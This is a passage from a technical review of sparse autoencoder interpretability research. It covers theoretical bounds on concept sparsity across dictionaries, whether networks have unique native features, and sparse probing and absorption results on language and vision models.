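As with two bases, one close match between a concept and a latent makes the bound trivial for every input. Coherence within a dictionary is also a maximum, so it has the same weakness. If two of 65,536 latents have a cosine of 0.5, the native bracket is zero whenever three or more features are active. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) call mutual coherence misleading for this reason in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They use the Babel function instead, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between any one atom and r others in the dictionary. It can replace μ_F(q − 1) in the bracket, which makes the bound much less sensitive to one unusual pair.

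A more direct remedy is to look at the code itself. The two-basis proof used Pythagoras to equate the squared length of x with the sum of its squared weights. When atoms overlap, the two differ, so let R be their ratio, ‖x‖² divided by the sum of the squared weights. R is below 1 when the active atoms partly cancel and above 1 when they reinforce one another. The steps of the old proof then give

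pq ≥ R_H R_F / μ²

where R_H belongs to the human code and R_F to the native one, and μ, as before, need only be the largest cosine between an active concept and an active feature. The brackets in the general theorem are worst-case values for R_H and R_F, and they can be far too pessimistic. For 80 features picked at random from the 65,536, random matrix theory puts R_F at about 0.74 or more, whatever the weights. The theorem's bracket for those 80 features is zero.

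So the theorem stops being useful at a dozen features mainly because it describes a whole dictionary by its worst pair. A researcher who has both codes for a particular input can compute R_H, R_F and the active cosines directly.

### Typical vectors are much denser than the minimum

A lower bound is also a poor guide to ordinary vectors if only rare ones come near it. The spike train is one of the rare ones. Candès and Romberg report that if its spikes stay in the same places but their heights change, the Fourier transform is almost always nonzero everywhere. For randomly chosen positions and frequencies, their explicit constants give a combined total of about 267 at d = 4096, compared with the worst-case minimum of 128. Below that total, with high probability, any signal confined to the chosen positions has at least half of its squared length outside the chosen frequencies, so the result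 still holds when errors are large. For other pairs of bases, they prove that the typical total grows like 1/μ² divided by a power of log d, while the worst case grows only like 1/μ. Kuppinger and colleagues extend results of this kind to general dictionaries and show that choosing atoms at random in only one part of the combined dictionary can be enough.

Tropp randomizes only the weights. If any s linearly independent atoms are mixed with weights drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, every exact code that uses none of those atoms needs more than √s/μ − s atoms, where μ is now the coherence of the combined dictionary. For two bases with μ = 1/64, a random mixture of 64 human directions needs more than 448 native ones, compared with 64 for the spike train.

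The vectors that a given set of features can exactly rebuild form a subspace. If that subspace contains a random mixture of five concepts, it must contain every mixture of them, including each concept on its own. So a combination can have a much shorter code in the network's own features than its concepts would suggest only if its weights are finely tuned.

Tropp's result gives a bound for the random dictionaries above, where the general theorem gave none. Their combined coherence is 0.098, so a random mixture of 15 concepts needs at least 25 features. The true minimum is far higher than this coherence bound, because any 4096 random directions in 4096 dimensions are linearly independent with probability one. A vector with exact codes in both dictionaries must therefore use at least 4097 atoms in total, so the mixture of 15 concepts needs at least 4082 features.

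But learned dictionaries are not random. Concept directions and SAE latents come from the same activation vectors, and a network is likely to represent a concept along directions where it already has features. The figure of 4097 also applies only to exact codes, and allowing a small error makes much shorter codes possible. The provable gap also shrinks as dictionaries grow. A second theorem by Tropp covers codes whose atoms are chosen at random from a dictionary in a large class of evenly spread ones. It shows that any code for the same vector with entirely different atoms must be longer by a factor of 1 + 2d/N. With 16 times as many atoms as dimensions (N = 16d), that is one eighth longer.

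### What learned dictionaries look like

How much a real network's features overlap depends partly on what the network needs. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for linear probes grows nearly quadratically with k. For m features, it must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and order k² log m is enough. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Giving the probes a bias and an activation function, as in an SAE's encoder, does not change this result much.

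Their proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions and has the same weakness as the brackets. Each of the k active features can change a reading by up to the coherence, and in the worst case these errors all add up. For 65,536 features in 4096 dimensions, with feature values between −1 and 1, the proof guarantees readings accurate to within 0.5 only if at most four features are active. If the errors have random signs, 80 active features produce a typical total error of about 0.14. A network that makes occasional mistakes can therefore have far more active features than the proof allows.

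Garg and colleagues show that a network can store features efficiently without keeping their directions nearly perpendicular. Adding the same long vector, say of length 3, to each of a set of nearly perpendicular directions gives vectors whose pairwise cosines are about 0.9. Probes can still separate the features if the probe vectors are nearly perpendicular to the added vector. With a coherence of 0.9, the native bracket reaches zero at three active features. Coherence can't be this high when the representation and probe vectors all have length close to 1, but the storage bounds don't require those lengths, so a network's coherence has to be measured.

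The measured overlap between features depends partly on the method used to find them. A standard SAE computes all its latents in one pass, so overlapping directions can cause false readings, like the one for "happy" in the earlier "cat" example. Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders therefore favour nearly perpendicular dictionaries. Their alternative, MP-SAE, builds on the classical matching pursuit algorithm. It picks the atom that best matches x, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. In the "cat" example, it picks "cat" first, and nothing remains to activate "happy".

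Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE and four standard SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and about 10 active per image. Measured by the Babel function, the MP-SAE dictionary was more coherent than the others, but the atoms active on any one image were less coherent. Among the standard SAEs, those with more coherent dictionaries also had more coherent active atoms on each image. The same contrast appeared in four large vision models, where MP-SAE also explained more variance at the same L0.

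The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested several SAEs on artificial data in which concepts form a hierarchy and the true overlaps are known. The data followed earlier findings from language models, where a general concept's direction tends to be perpendicular to those of its subtypes, while the subtypes' directions may overlap. MP-SAE recovered both the overlap within levels and the separation between them. The standard designs did not, so low coherence in a standard SAE may come partly from its encoder rather than from the network. If human concepts are arranged this way, "beagle" and "poodle" may have a large cosine and still seldom be active together.

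In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure how much features overlap when they are active together. They define the effective interference between two features as the cosine of the features' directions times the average product of their weights in the code, so a pair that is never active together scores zero however similar its directions are. They trained four kinds of SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 latents of which 40 were active. During training, the overall geometric overlap in the dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. In the most constrained design, where the encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions and there is no bias, features that were often and strongly active together ended up close to perpendicular.

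Ordinary SAEs have separate encoder and decoder directions, and their active features mostly reinforce one another. Costa and Tolooshams found that the interactions between features, summed by absolute value, amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. After positive and negative interactions cancelled, a net positive 15–25% remained. The squared weights therefore make up the other 75–85%, which puts R_F at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 on average. The layer has 768 dimensions, so by the Welch bound even a perfect dictionary of this width would have a native bracket of zero at 30 active features. The general theorem is trivial for these SAEs, but the cancellation it allows for does not occur on average.

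The remaining quantities are the cross cosines, which are the cosines between concepts and features. With R_H and R_F set to 1, the bound implies that if p concepts and q features describe the same vector exactly, at least one active concept and one active feature have a cosine of at least 1/√(pq) with each other. The columns below are the L0 targets of Gemma Scope 2.

| Active concepts | L0 = 10 | L0 = 50 | L0 = 100 | L0 = 150 |
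|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

An R_F of 1.3 would raise these values by 14%, but they would still be very small. Among five random concepts and 100 random features in 4096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.05, so unrelated directions meet the requirement of 0.045. With a single concept, the requirement is 0.1, and the largest cosine with 100 random features is typically only about 0.04. So at the sparsity of real SAEs, the bound requires more alignment than chance would produce mainly when the human description is a single concept.

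## Does a network have a single set of native features?

Every bound so far compares the human dictionary with one native dictionary, but a network could have several. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, constructed an example in which different parts of a network use different dictionaries for the same activation vector.

### Animals and attributes

Suppose a language model has a separate direction for each of 1,000 animals, only a few of which appear in any one text. All 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the activation space. That subspace also contains 50 attribute directions, such as furriness, size and tail length, which we assume are perpendicular. The elephant direction is then a weighted sum of the attribute directions, with weights that reflect an elephant's attributes.

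Some of the model's circuits (groups of connected components that carry out one piece of the computation) use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions, and one of these might connect a furry animal in the room with trouble for people with allergies. Circuits that deal with houses or economies might also use the size direction.

If an animal's 50 attribute weights are all equal in size, each is 1/√50 or −1/√50, about ±0.14, because the animal's direction has length one. Its code has one nonzero weight in the animal dictionary and 50 in the attribute dictionary. If all the animals are like this, every cosine between an animal and an attribute has size 1/√50, so the bound 1/μ² is 50, which equals the product of the two counts. Even an approximate description that keeps 90% of the squared length needs 45 attributes. The network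 computes with both dictionaries, so both are native, and the trade-off is between two sets of the network's own features.

Anyone who diagrams these circuits has to choose between the dictionaries. If the nodes are animals, the circuit for elephant facts has one input, but the circuit that reads size has 1,000, because every animal contributes a little to size. If the nodes are attributes, the size circuit has one input and the elephant circuit has 50.

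Using both sets of nodes at once doesn't work either. The weighted animal nodes add up to x, and so do the weighted attribute nodes, so together they add up to 2x. Halving all the weights corrects the total, but the weights no longer equal the values the circuits read. The elephant circuit would get half its input from the elephant node and the other half through the 50 attribute nodes.

Several people who replied to Bushnaq objected that the attributes are the true base units. They argued that if the model represents an elephant only as a sum of attributes, it could not distinguish a small pink elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. They compared the animals to the "red triangle" problem, where an SAE learns a latent for "red triangle" even though colour and shape vary independently and separate latents for "red" and "triangle" would be better.

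Bushnaq answered that calling the attributes base units doesn't remove the circuits that read the elephant direction, and that a diagram drawn in attributes makes those circuits very hard to recognise. He also offered a modified example with 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has its own random component. This model can tell the elephant from the rabbit. A dictionary of attributes and these extra components needs up to 51 atoms to represent an elephant, while a dictionary of whole animals still needs one.

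The objectors' dictionary describes the network better if the circuits read only the animal's own component, but both dictionaries are needed if the circuits read the whole direction, including the attributes. Bushnaq guesses that the second case is common in language models, because there is little reason for a model's many circuits to share a basis, but he hasn't measured how common it is.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

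An SAE trained on the animal network could find either vocabulary. Animals give shorter codes but need 1,000 latents, while attributes need only 50, so the result would probably depend on the size of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies how size affects real SAEs. It calls a set of features canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the features do not divide into smaller ones.

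"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are complete by "stitching" them, which means adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents and were all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. Adding a latent whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding a latent with a closer match tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterpart has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

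To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

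The training penalty explains why large SAEs learn such compounds. To describe three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for each coloured shape. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so only one is active for each coloured shape. The larger SAE has a lower L0, but it has learned nothing new about colour or shape.

Still, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions, so the Einstein direction may contain something that its listed parts do not. Splitting a direction also does not show that the network never uses it whole. The elephant direction splits neatly into attributes too, even though the network has circuits that read "elephant". The experiments therefore suggest that making an SAE larger will not produce a single list of indivisible features, but they do not show which level of description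 the network's circuits use.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features, depending on the random seed that sets their initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

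Later measurements on smaller models showed more agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used one layer of GPT-2 to train 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some latent in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

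The cosine threshold of 0.7 is loose. When two directions have that cosine, only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other, so a "reappearing" latent can still differ a great deal from its match.

The unstable latents matter less to the network. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of latents, removing stable ones damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for the difference in frequency.

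They suggest that many unstable latents are different choices of axes for the same region of the space. In an artificial test, they placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but their latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, and with 20 features in it, sparsity gives little reason to choose one pair over another.

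In GPT-2, too, the directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one run fitted those of other runs. But the unstable latents were spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces that large would overlap heavily anyway. The artificial test is therefore better evidence for the explanation than the GPT-2 result.

If SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same features, that might show they have found the true ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between seeds. They cite a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their atoms. Both must reconstruct the same data exactly with k active atoms, neither may give two different k-atom codes for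 the same vector, and the data must cover enough combinations of atoms. The number of examples that guarantees this coverage is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k atoms. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. In a small simulation with 16 true features, Song and colleagues recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, although the formula gives 940,800.

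The consistency measure pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. For SAEs that keep only the k most active latents (TopK SAEs), trained on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. These scores come from the best settings in a search that selected for consistency, so an SAE trained for other purposes may score lower.

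The studies also disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues got their highest scores from TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which penalize the sum of the weights, were more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but in their comparison the older SAEs also rebuilt the activations less well.

Disagreement between seeds does not prove that there are no true features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were true features, its latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two such SAEs matched each other with only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed several good solutions. Agreement doesn't prove that true features exist, either. If the training penalty favours animals over attributes, every seed may find animals, and their agreement would not be evidence about the circuits that read attributes.

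Part of the inconsistency comes from the SAE's one-pass encoder. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) removed the encoder. For each activation vector, their method, ConSDL, searches step by step for a few atoms in the current dictionary that can represent it, then recalculates their weights without the sparsity penalty, which would shrink them. It also penalizes atoms that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. Across two vision models and two language models, the average cosine between matched atoms from different seeds was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the best. The gain over the best SAE design was larger for the weights, whose average correlation between seeds was 0.78, or 13.3% higher.

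The features ConSDL finds still depend on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary with about 3,000 atoms for the vision model CLIP, Choi and colleagues found one atom for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six atoms corresponded to that one, representing features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. A better algorithm can therefore help researchers agree on a dictionary of a given size, but it doesn't determine which size to use. Choi and colleagues tested only models with 768-dimensional activations, so it is unclear whether the agreement would hold in large models.

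### What an adjective does to a noun's latents

With a fixed dictionary, one might expect a concept to always activate the same latents, and other concepts to add their own. For example, a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should remain active when the text mentions its colour.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether adjectives before a noun change which latents are active at the noun. They used 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five compatible adjectives before each noun. The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that were active without them, and adding more adjectives switched off more latents. The pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

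Some of this loss is less drastic than it sounds, because Bolik and colleagues counted latents as on or off, regardless of strength. In the smallest model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer were close to their activation threshold at the noun, so a small change could have switched them off. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, which may already have used them.

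Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific latent such as "yellow shovel" replaces the general one. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same losses. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that overlap between latent directions can explain the whole effect. Whatever the cause, a list of native features for "shovel" taken from one sentence may be substantially wrong for another. The ks rule for combining concepts still holds, because it adds fixed directions, but the code an SAE produces for a combination need not be the sum of the codes for its parts.

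### Are the network's own axes special?

Neurons avoid the problem of seeds and sizes, since a trained network has only one set of them. Their axes might be arbitrary, though. Rotating a layer's activation vectors and undoing the rotation at the start of the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If rotated axes match human concepts as well as the original ones do, there is no reason to study individual neurons.

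*Network Dissection* (2017) describes this test on AlexNet, an early image network. The test counted how many different visual concepts matched individual units as the rotation increased. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that a full rotation significantly reduced this number, whether the network was trained on photographs of places or on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled images. The original axes therefore had some meaning that random ones did not.

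In language models the effect is much weaker. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them, using the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. For each unit in one model, the study found the axis in another model that correlated best with it on some sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. The average was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 for randomly rotated ones, and the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. In Pythia models the gap was close to zero before training and grew during training, so the models learn most of it.

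De Varda and colleagues found similar gaps when they matched the axes to human brain recordings and to labelled features of grammar and word meaning. The best rotation they found always beat the original axes, usually by a wide margin. A single rotation worked about as well for all 16 labelled linguistic tasks as separate rotations did. So the residual stream has axes that match these human labels far better than its own units do, though the units still match them better than chance.

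There is a stronger case for calling the neurons inside the feedforward layers native, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, so rotating their activations would change the result unless the rotation were undone first. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE latents are. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. "Sparse" here means that few neurons matter to one task, even though nearly all of them may be nonzero on every input. By that standard, neurons and SAE latents can both give a short account of what the network does, although they are quite different dictionaries.

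### Features without a complete catalogue

All these comparisons assume that the network's computation can be written as a list of features, even if researchers disagree about the list. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has questioned this assumption. He distinguishes the well-supported claim that networks represent many things as directions from what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that every variable in the computation is a direction and every such direction has a simple human meaning. If the strong hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network.

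Smith's objections to the two parts of this view are separate. A direction can have a clear function without a readable meaning. For example, a program may contain a variable that counts how many times it has repeated a step, and this count corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at which inputs raise the count would struggle to understand it. A latent like this would be native to the network, and its code might be sparse, but no human concept would match it.

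His other objection is that a system can contain knowledge without storing it as a variable. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions gave it the best average result. The choice is stored somewhere, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Likewise, many small circuits may together make a network follow the rule for how a knight moves, though none of them represents the rule. Adding atoms to the dictionary would not uncover such knowledge.

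Researchers can test parts of the strong hypothesis. De Varda and colleagues cite work that found that language models represent days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Two perpendicular directions can describe a circle, but any other perpendicular pair in the same plane describes it equally well, so no pair is special. Such findings count against a unique list of one-dimensional features. They provide less evidence about how much knowledge is stored only in how circuits behave. Smith concedes that many meaningful directions exist and that SAEs are useful for finding them.

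Whether a short human explanation must be long in native terms therefore depends on which dictionary counts as native. In Bushnaq's network, the single human concept "elephant" is coded by one native atom or 50, depending on which circuits one wants to explain. For a real network, a claim of native sparsity always refers to a particular estimated dictionary, with its own layer, size, training method and seed. To attribute the sparsity to the network itself, a researcher would at least have to find it again after changing the dictionary's seed and size, and show that the circuits in question use the dictionary's features.

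## Can a few native features predict a human concept?

Once a researcher has chosen a dictionary, the easiest test is whether a few of its features can predict a human label. This requires less than reconstructing the concept's direction. In the Hadamard example, one native weight was enough to detect a concept whose direction took all four to reconstruct.

### How sparse probing works

The standard test is k-sparse probing. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used it to find neurons that respond to one particular kind of context, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) bases its version on their study. Most recent work applies the method to SAE latents rather than neurons.

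Suppose the concept is "French text". The researcher runs French and non-French texts through the model and encodes the activation vectors with the SAE, which gives every text a list of latent values. Each latent i then gets a score:

score(i) = |average value of latent i on French texts − its average on other texts|

The researcher keeps the k highest-scoring latents, fits a linear probe to their values, and measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. Repeating this for different values of k gives a curve of accuracy against k.

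The shape of the curve depends on how the dictionary divides the concept among its latents. Suppose half of the texts are French. If one latent is active on exactly those texts, accuracy is 100% at k = 1 and further latents add nothing. If instead ten latents each cover a different tenth of the French texts, one latent gives 55% accuracy, five give 75%, and ten give 100%. A curve that levels off within the first few latents therefore means that a few features are enough to predict the label, while one that rises slowly suggests that the concept is spread over many.

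A curve can also be low and flat, either because the latents miss the concept or because the activations contain no information about it. To tell these cases apart, one needs the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole activation vector.

The ranking is crude. It favours latents with large values, so a latent that averages 6 on French texts and 4 on others outranks one that is always 1 on French texts and 0 elsewhere, even though the second detects French perfectly. It also scores each latent alone, so the top five may all be active on the same texts. The k at which the curve levels off therefore depends on the ranking, and might be smaller with a better one. According to Karvonen and colleagues, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that the simple ranking does about as well as more complicated methods.

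### Scores in language models

Karvonen and colleagues built 35 yes-or-no tasks from five collections of text. The tasks include identifying a document's language, a person's profession from a biography, the programming language of a piece of code and the topic of a news story. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and the probes use k latents, where k is 1, 2 or 5. At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs did significantly better than a probe given k of the raw numbers in the activation vector, which scored 0.65. Their advantage over principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, grew substantially between k = 1 and k = 5, as one would expect if many of these concepts require more than one latent. Scores differed little between SAE designs.

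In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) set a harder test with 113 tasks, now known as SAE-Probes. Some are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are subtle, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

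Kantamneni and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with up to a million latents, and compared the SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. SAE probes performed best on only 2.2% of the datasets. They improved as k, the number of latents in the probe, grew, so the researchers used 16 latents for readability and 128 for better performance. SAE width hardly affected the results, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes.

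They also asked whether SAE probes would help someone who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. That person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and end up with slightly worse test results. SAE probes gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. On 60 of the datasets, taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised the SAE probes' share of wins to 19.6%, but a better baseline that also used the whole text cut it to 8.7%.

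Two studies scored newer SAEs on the same 113 tasks with very small k. Choi and colleagues compared their encoder-free method, ConSDL, with six SAE designs on two small language models, using about 12,000 latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used whitened Gemma-2-2B activations, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. The last row gives results for one of its SAE configurations, averaged over five seeds.

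| Model | Source | AUC, 1 latent | AUC, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Choi and colleagues | 0.67–0.73 | 0.74–0.80 |
| GPT-2 Small | Choi and colleagues | 0.67–0.75 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B, whitened | *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | 0.79 | 0.86 |

For Gemma-2-2B, a probe with one latent ranks a positive example below a negative one about 21% of the time. Adding four more latents reduces that to 14%, removing about a third of the errors. So a single latent carries a good deal of information about a typical concept, but the ranking is still improving at five latents (k = 5).

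The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the SAE design. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beats its baselines on the SAEBench tasks but only marginally on the 113 tasks. Averages over so many tasks also hide large differences between them. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, while the best latent for headlines from the Obama years reached 0.78.

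The gap between SAE probes and raw-activation probes also appears when every concept is a single native feature, so it doesn't prove that concepts are spread over many features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known directions. It measures detection by F1, which is high only when a detector has both high precision (most of its detections are correct) and high recall (it finds most of the true cases). The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes on the activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. Some of the shortfall in real models may therefore come from SAEs that estimate the native features badly.

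### Splitting and absorption

Even a well-trained SAE can spread one concept over several latents, and sparsity itself encourages this.

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, they observed feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. The training method also affects how finely a concept splits. Choi and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same size for the vision model CLIP. A standard SAE had one latent for beer bottles and related objects. ConSDL had five atoms whose cosine similarity to that latent was above 0.7, and they responded to more specific features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A probe for "beer bottle" might need several of these atoms to match the one broad latent.

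However, a finer dictionary does not always give a shallower curve. On image classes in CLIP, ConSDL's score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.52 with one atom to 0.55 with five, while the score for one of the SAE designs rose from 0.24 to 0.50. The network and the classes were the same, so the difference between the curves came entirely from the dictionaries.

Absorption affects pairs of concepts in which one implies the other. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each would activate both on a text about pigs. The SAE can save one active latent by adding the mammal direction to the "pig" latent and leaving the "mammal" latent off. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower, but the "mammal" latent now means "mammal, except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on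 the other 5%, because more specific latents have absorbed the feature for those words.

Absorption and splitting affect the probing curve differently. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a latent that misses 5% of the S words and makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 97.5%. Gaining the remaining 2.5 points may take dozens of latents for particular words, so the curve starts high and then rises slowly. When a concept splits into ten equal parts, the curve starts low and climbs steadily. A researcher who looks only at k = 1 will notice this kind of splitting but may miss the absorption.

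Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption on the first letters of words. To allow for splitting, they raise k one step at a time and add a latent to a letter's main group if it improves F1 by more than 0.03. On words where the main group accounts for too little of the letter's probe direction, they calculate what share of the SAE's contribution along that direction comes from other latents. If the main latents contribute 2 units and the others 6, the absorption score is 0.75. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. This design trains a series of nested dictionaries, so the smallest has to reconstruct the activations without help from the more specialised latents.

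### Groups of latents for birds and objects

If concepts are split across latents, it makes sense to match each concept to a group of latents chosen to complement one another. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and images of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. Most of the SAEs had 32 active latents per image.

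Their procedure treats each latent as either on or off. It picks the latent that best matches the images with the attribute, removes the images that this latent covers, and then looks for the latent that best matches the rest. The group of chosen latents counts as on if any of them is on. The search stops when adding another latent would not improve the group's F1, or when the group reaches a size limit.

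A small example shows why the selection rule matters. Suppose that among ten images, images 1 to 5 show a striped breast. Latent A is on for images 1 to 3, B for 4 and 5, and C for 1 to 8. C has the highest F1 of any single latent, at 0.77 against 0.75 for A. But C already covers every striped image, and adding more latents cannot remove its three false alarms. Klotz and colleagues therefore prefer a score that gives more weight to precision. Selecting by that score gives A first and then B, which together match the attribute perfectly.

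In one SAE trained on CLIP activations, with a limit of 20 latents per attribute, half of the 312 bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. Average scores levelled off at about three latents per attribute, so Klotz and colleagues used three as their standard limit.

Larger dictionaries offer more chances for a lucky match, and even an untrained SAE with random weights scores higher as it grows. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's F1 from the trained one's. For a Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP activations of the scenes, groups of up to ten latents beat the untrained baseline by 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 latents and by 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten latents with the best individual scores gave margins of 0.08 and 0.16, so most of a group's benefit comes from choosing latents that complement one another. Matches were generally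 better for objects than for bird attributes. On CLIP activations of the birds, all the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained directly on the activations.

A good match may still come from a coincidence in the photographs, so Klotz and colleagues also changed one attribute at a time. They used an image-editing model to turn a plain breast into a spotted one, or to remove an umbrella from a street scene, with instructions to leave the rest of the image unchanged. After checking, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. A group scores +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 if nothing changes. For birds, the final score is the average for the added attribute's group minus the average for the removed attribute's group, so the maximum is 2. The scene edits only remove attributes, so their maximum is 1.

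Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on this test, as they should. Two popular measures of whether each latent has a single meaning were much worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from random ones. Groups matched to unedited attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, so the responses were also fairly specific. Editing errors may explain some of these switches. When Klotz and colleagues rechecked bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected about one in ten.

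Enlarging the dictionary often improved the match while weakening the response to edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP activations of the birds, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the match improved for all four designs until it levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the response declined for three of them, though one declined only at 4,096. The Matryoshka SAE's response kept improving up to 2,048. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and the Matryoshka SAE's response on the birds improved with size. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, groups with better matches also responded better on the birds, but match and response were almost unrelated on the scenes.

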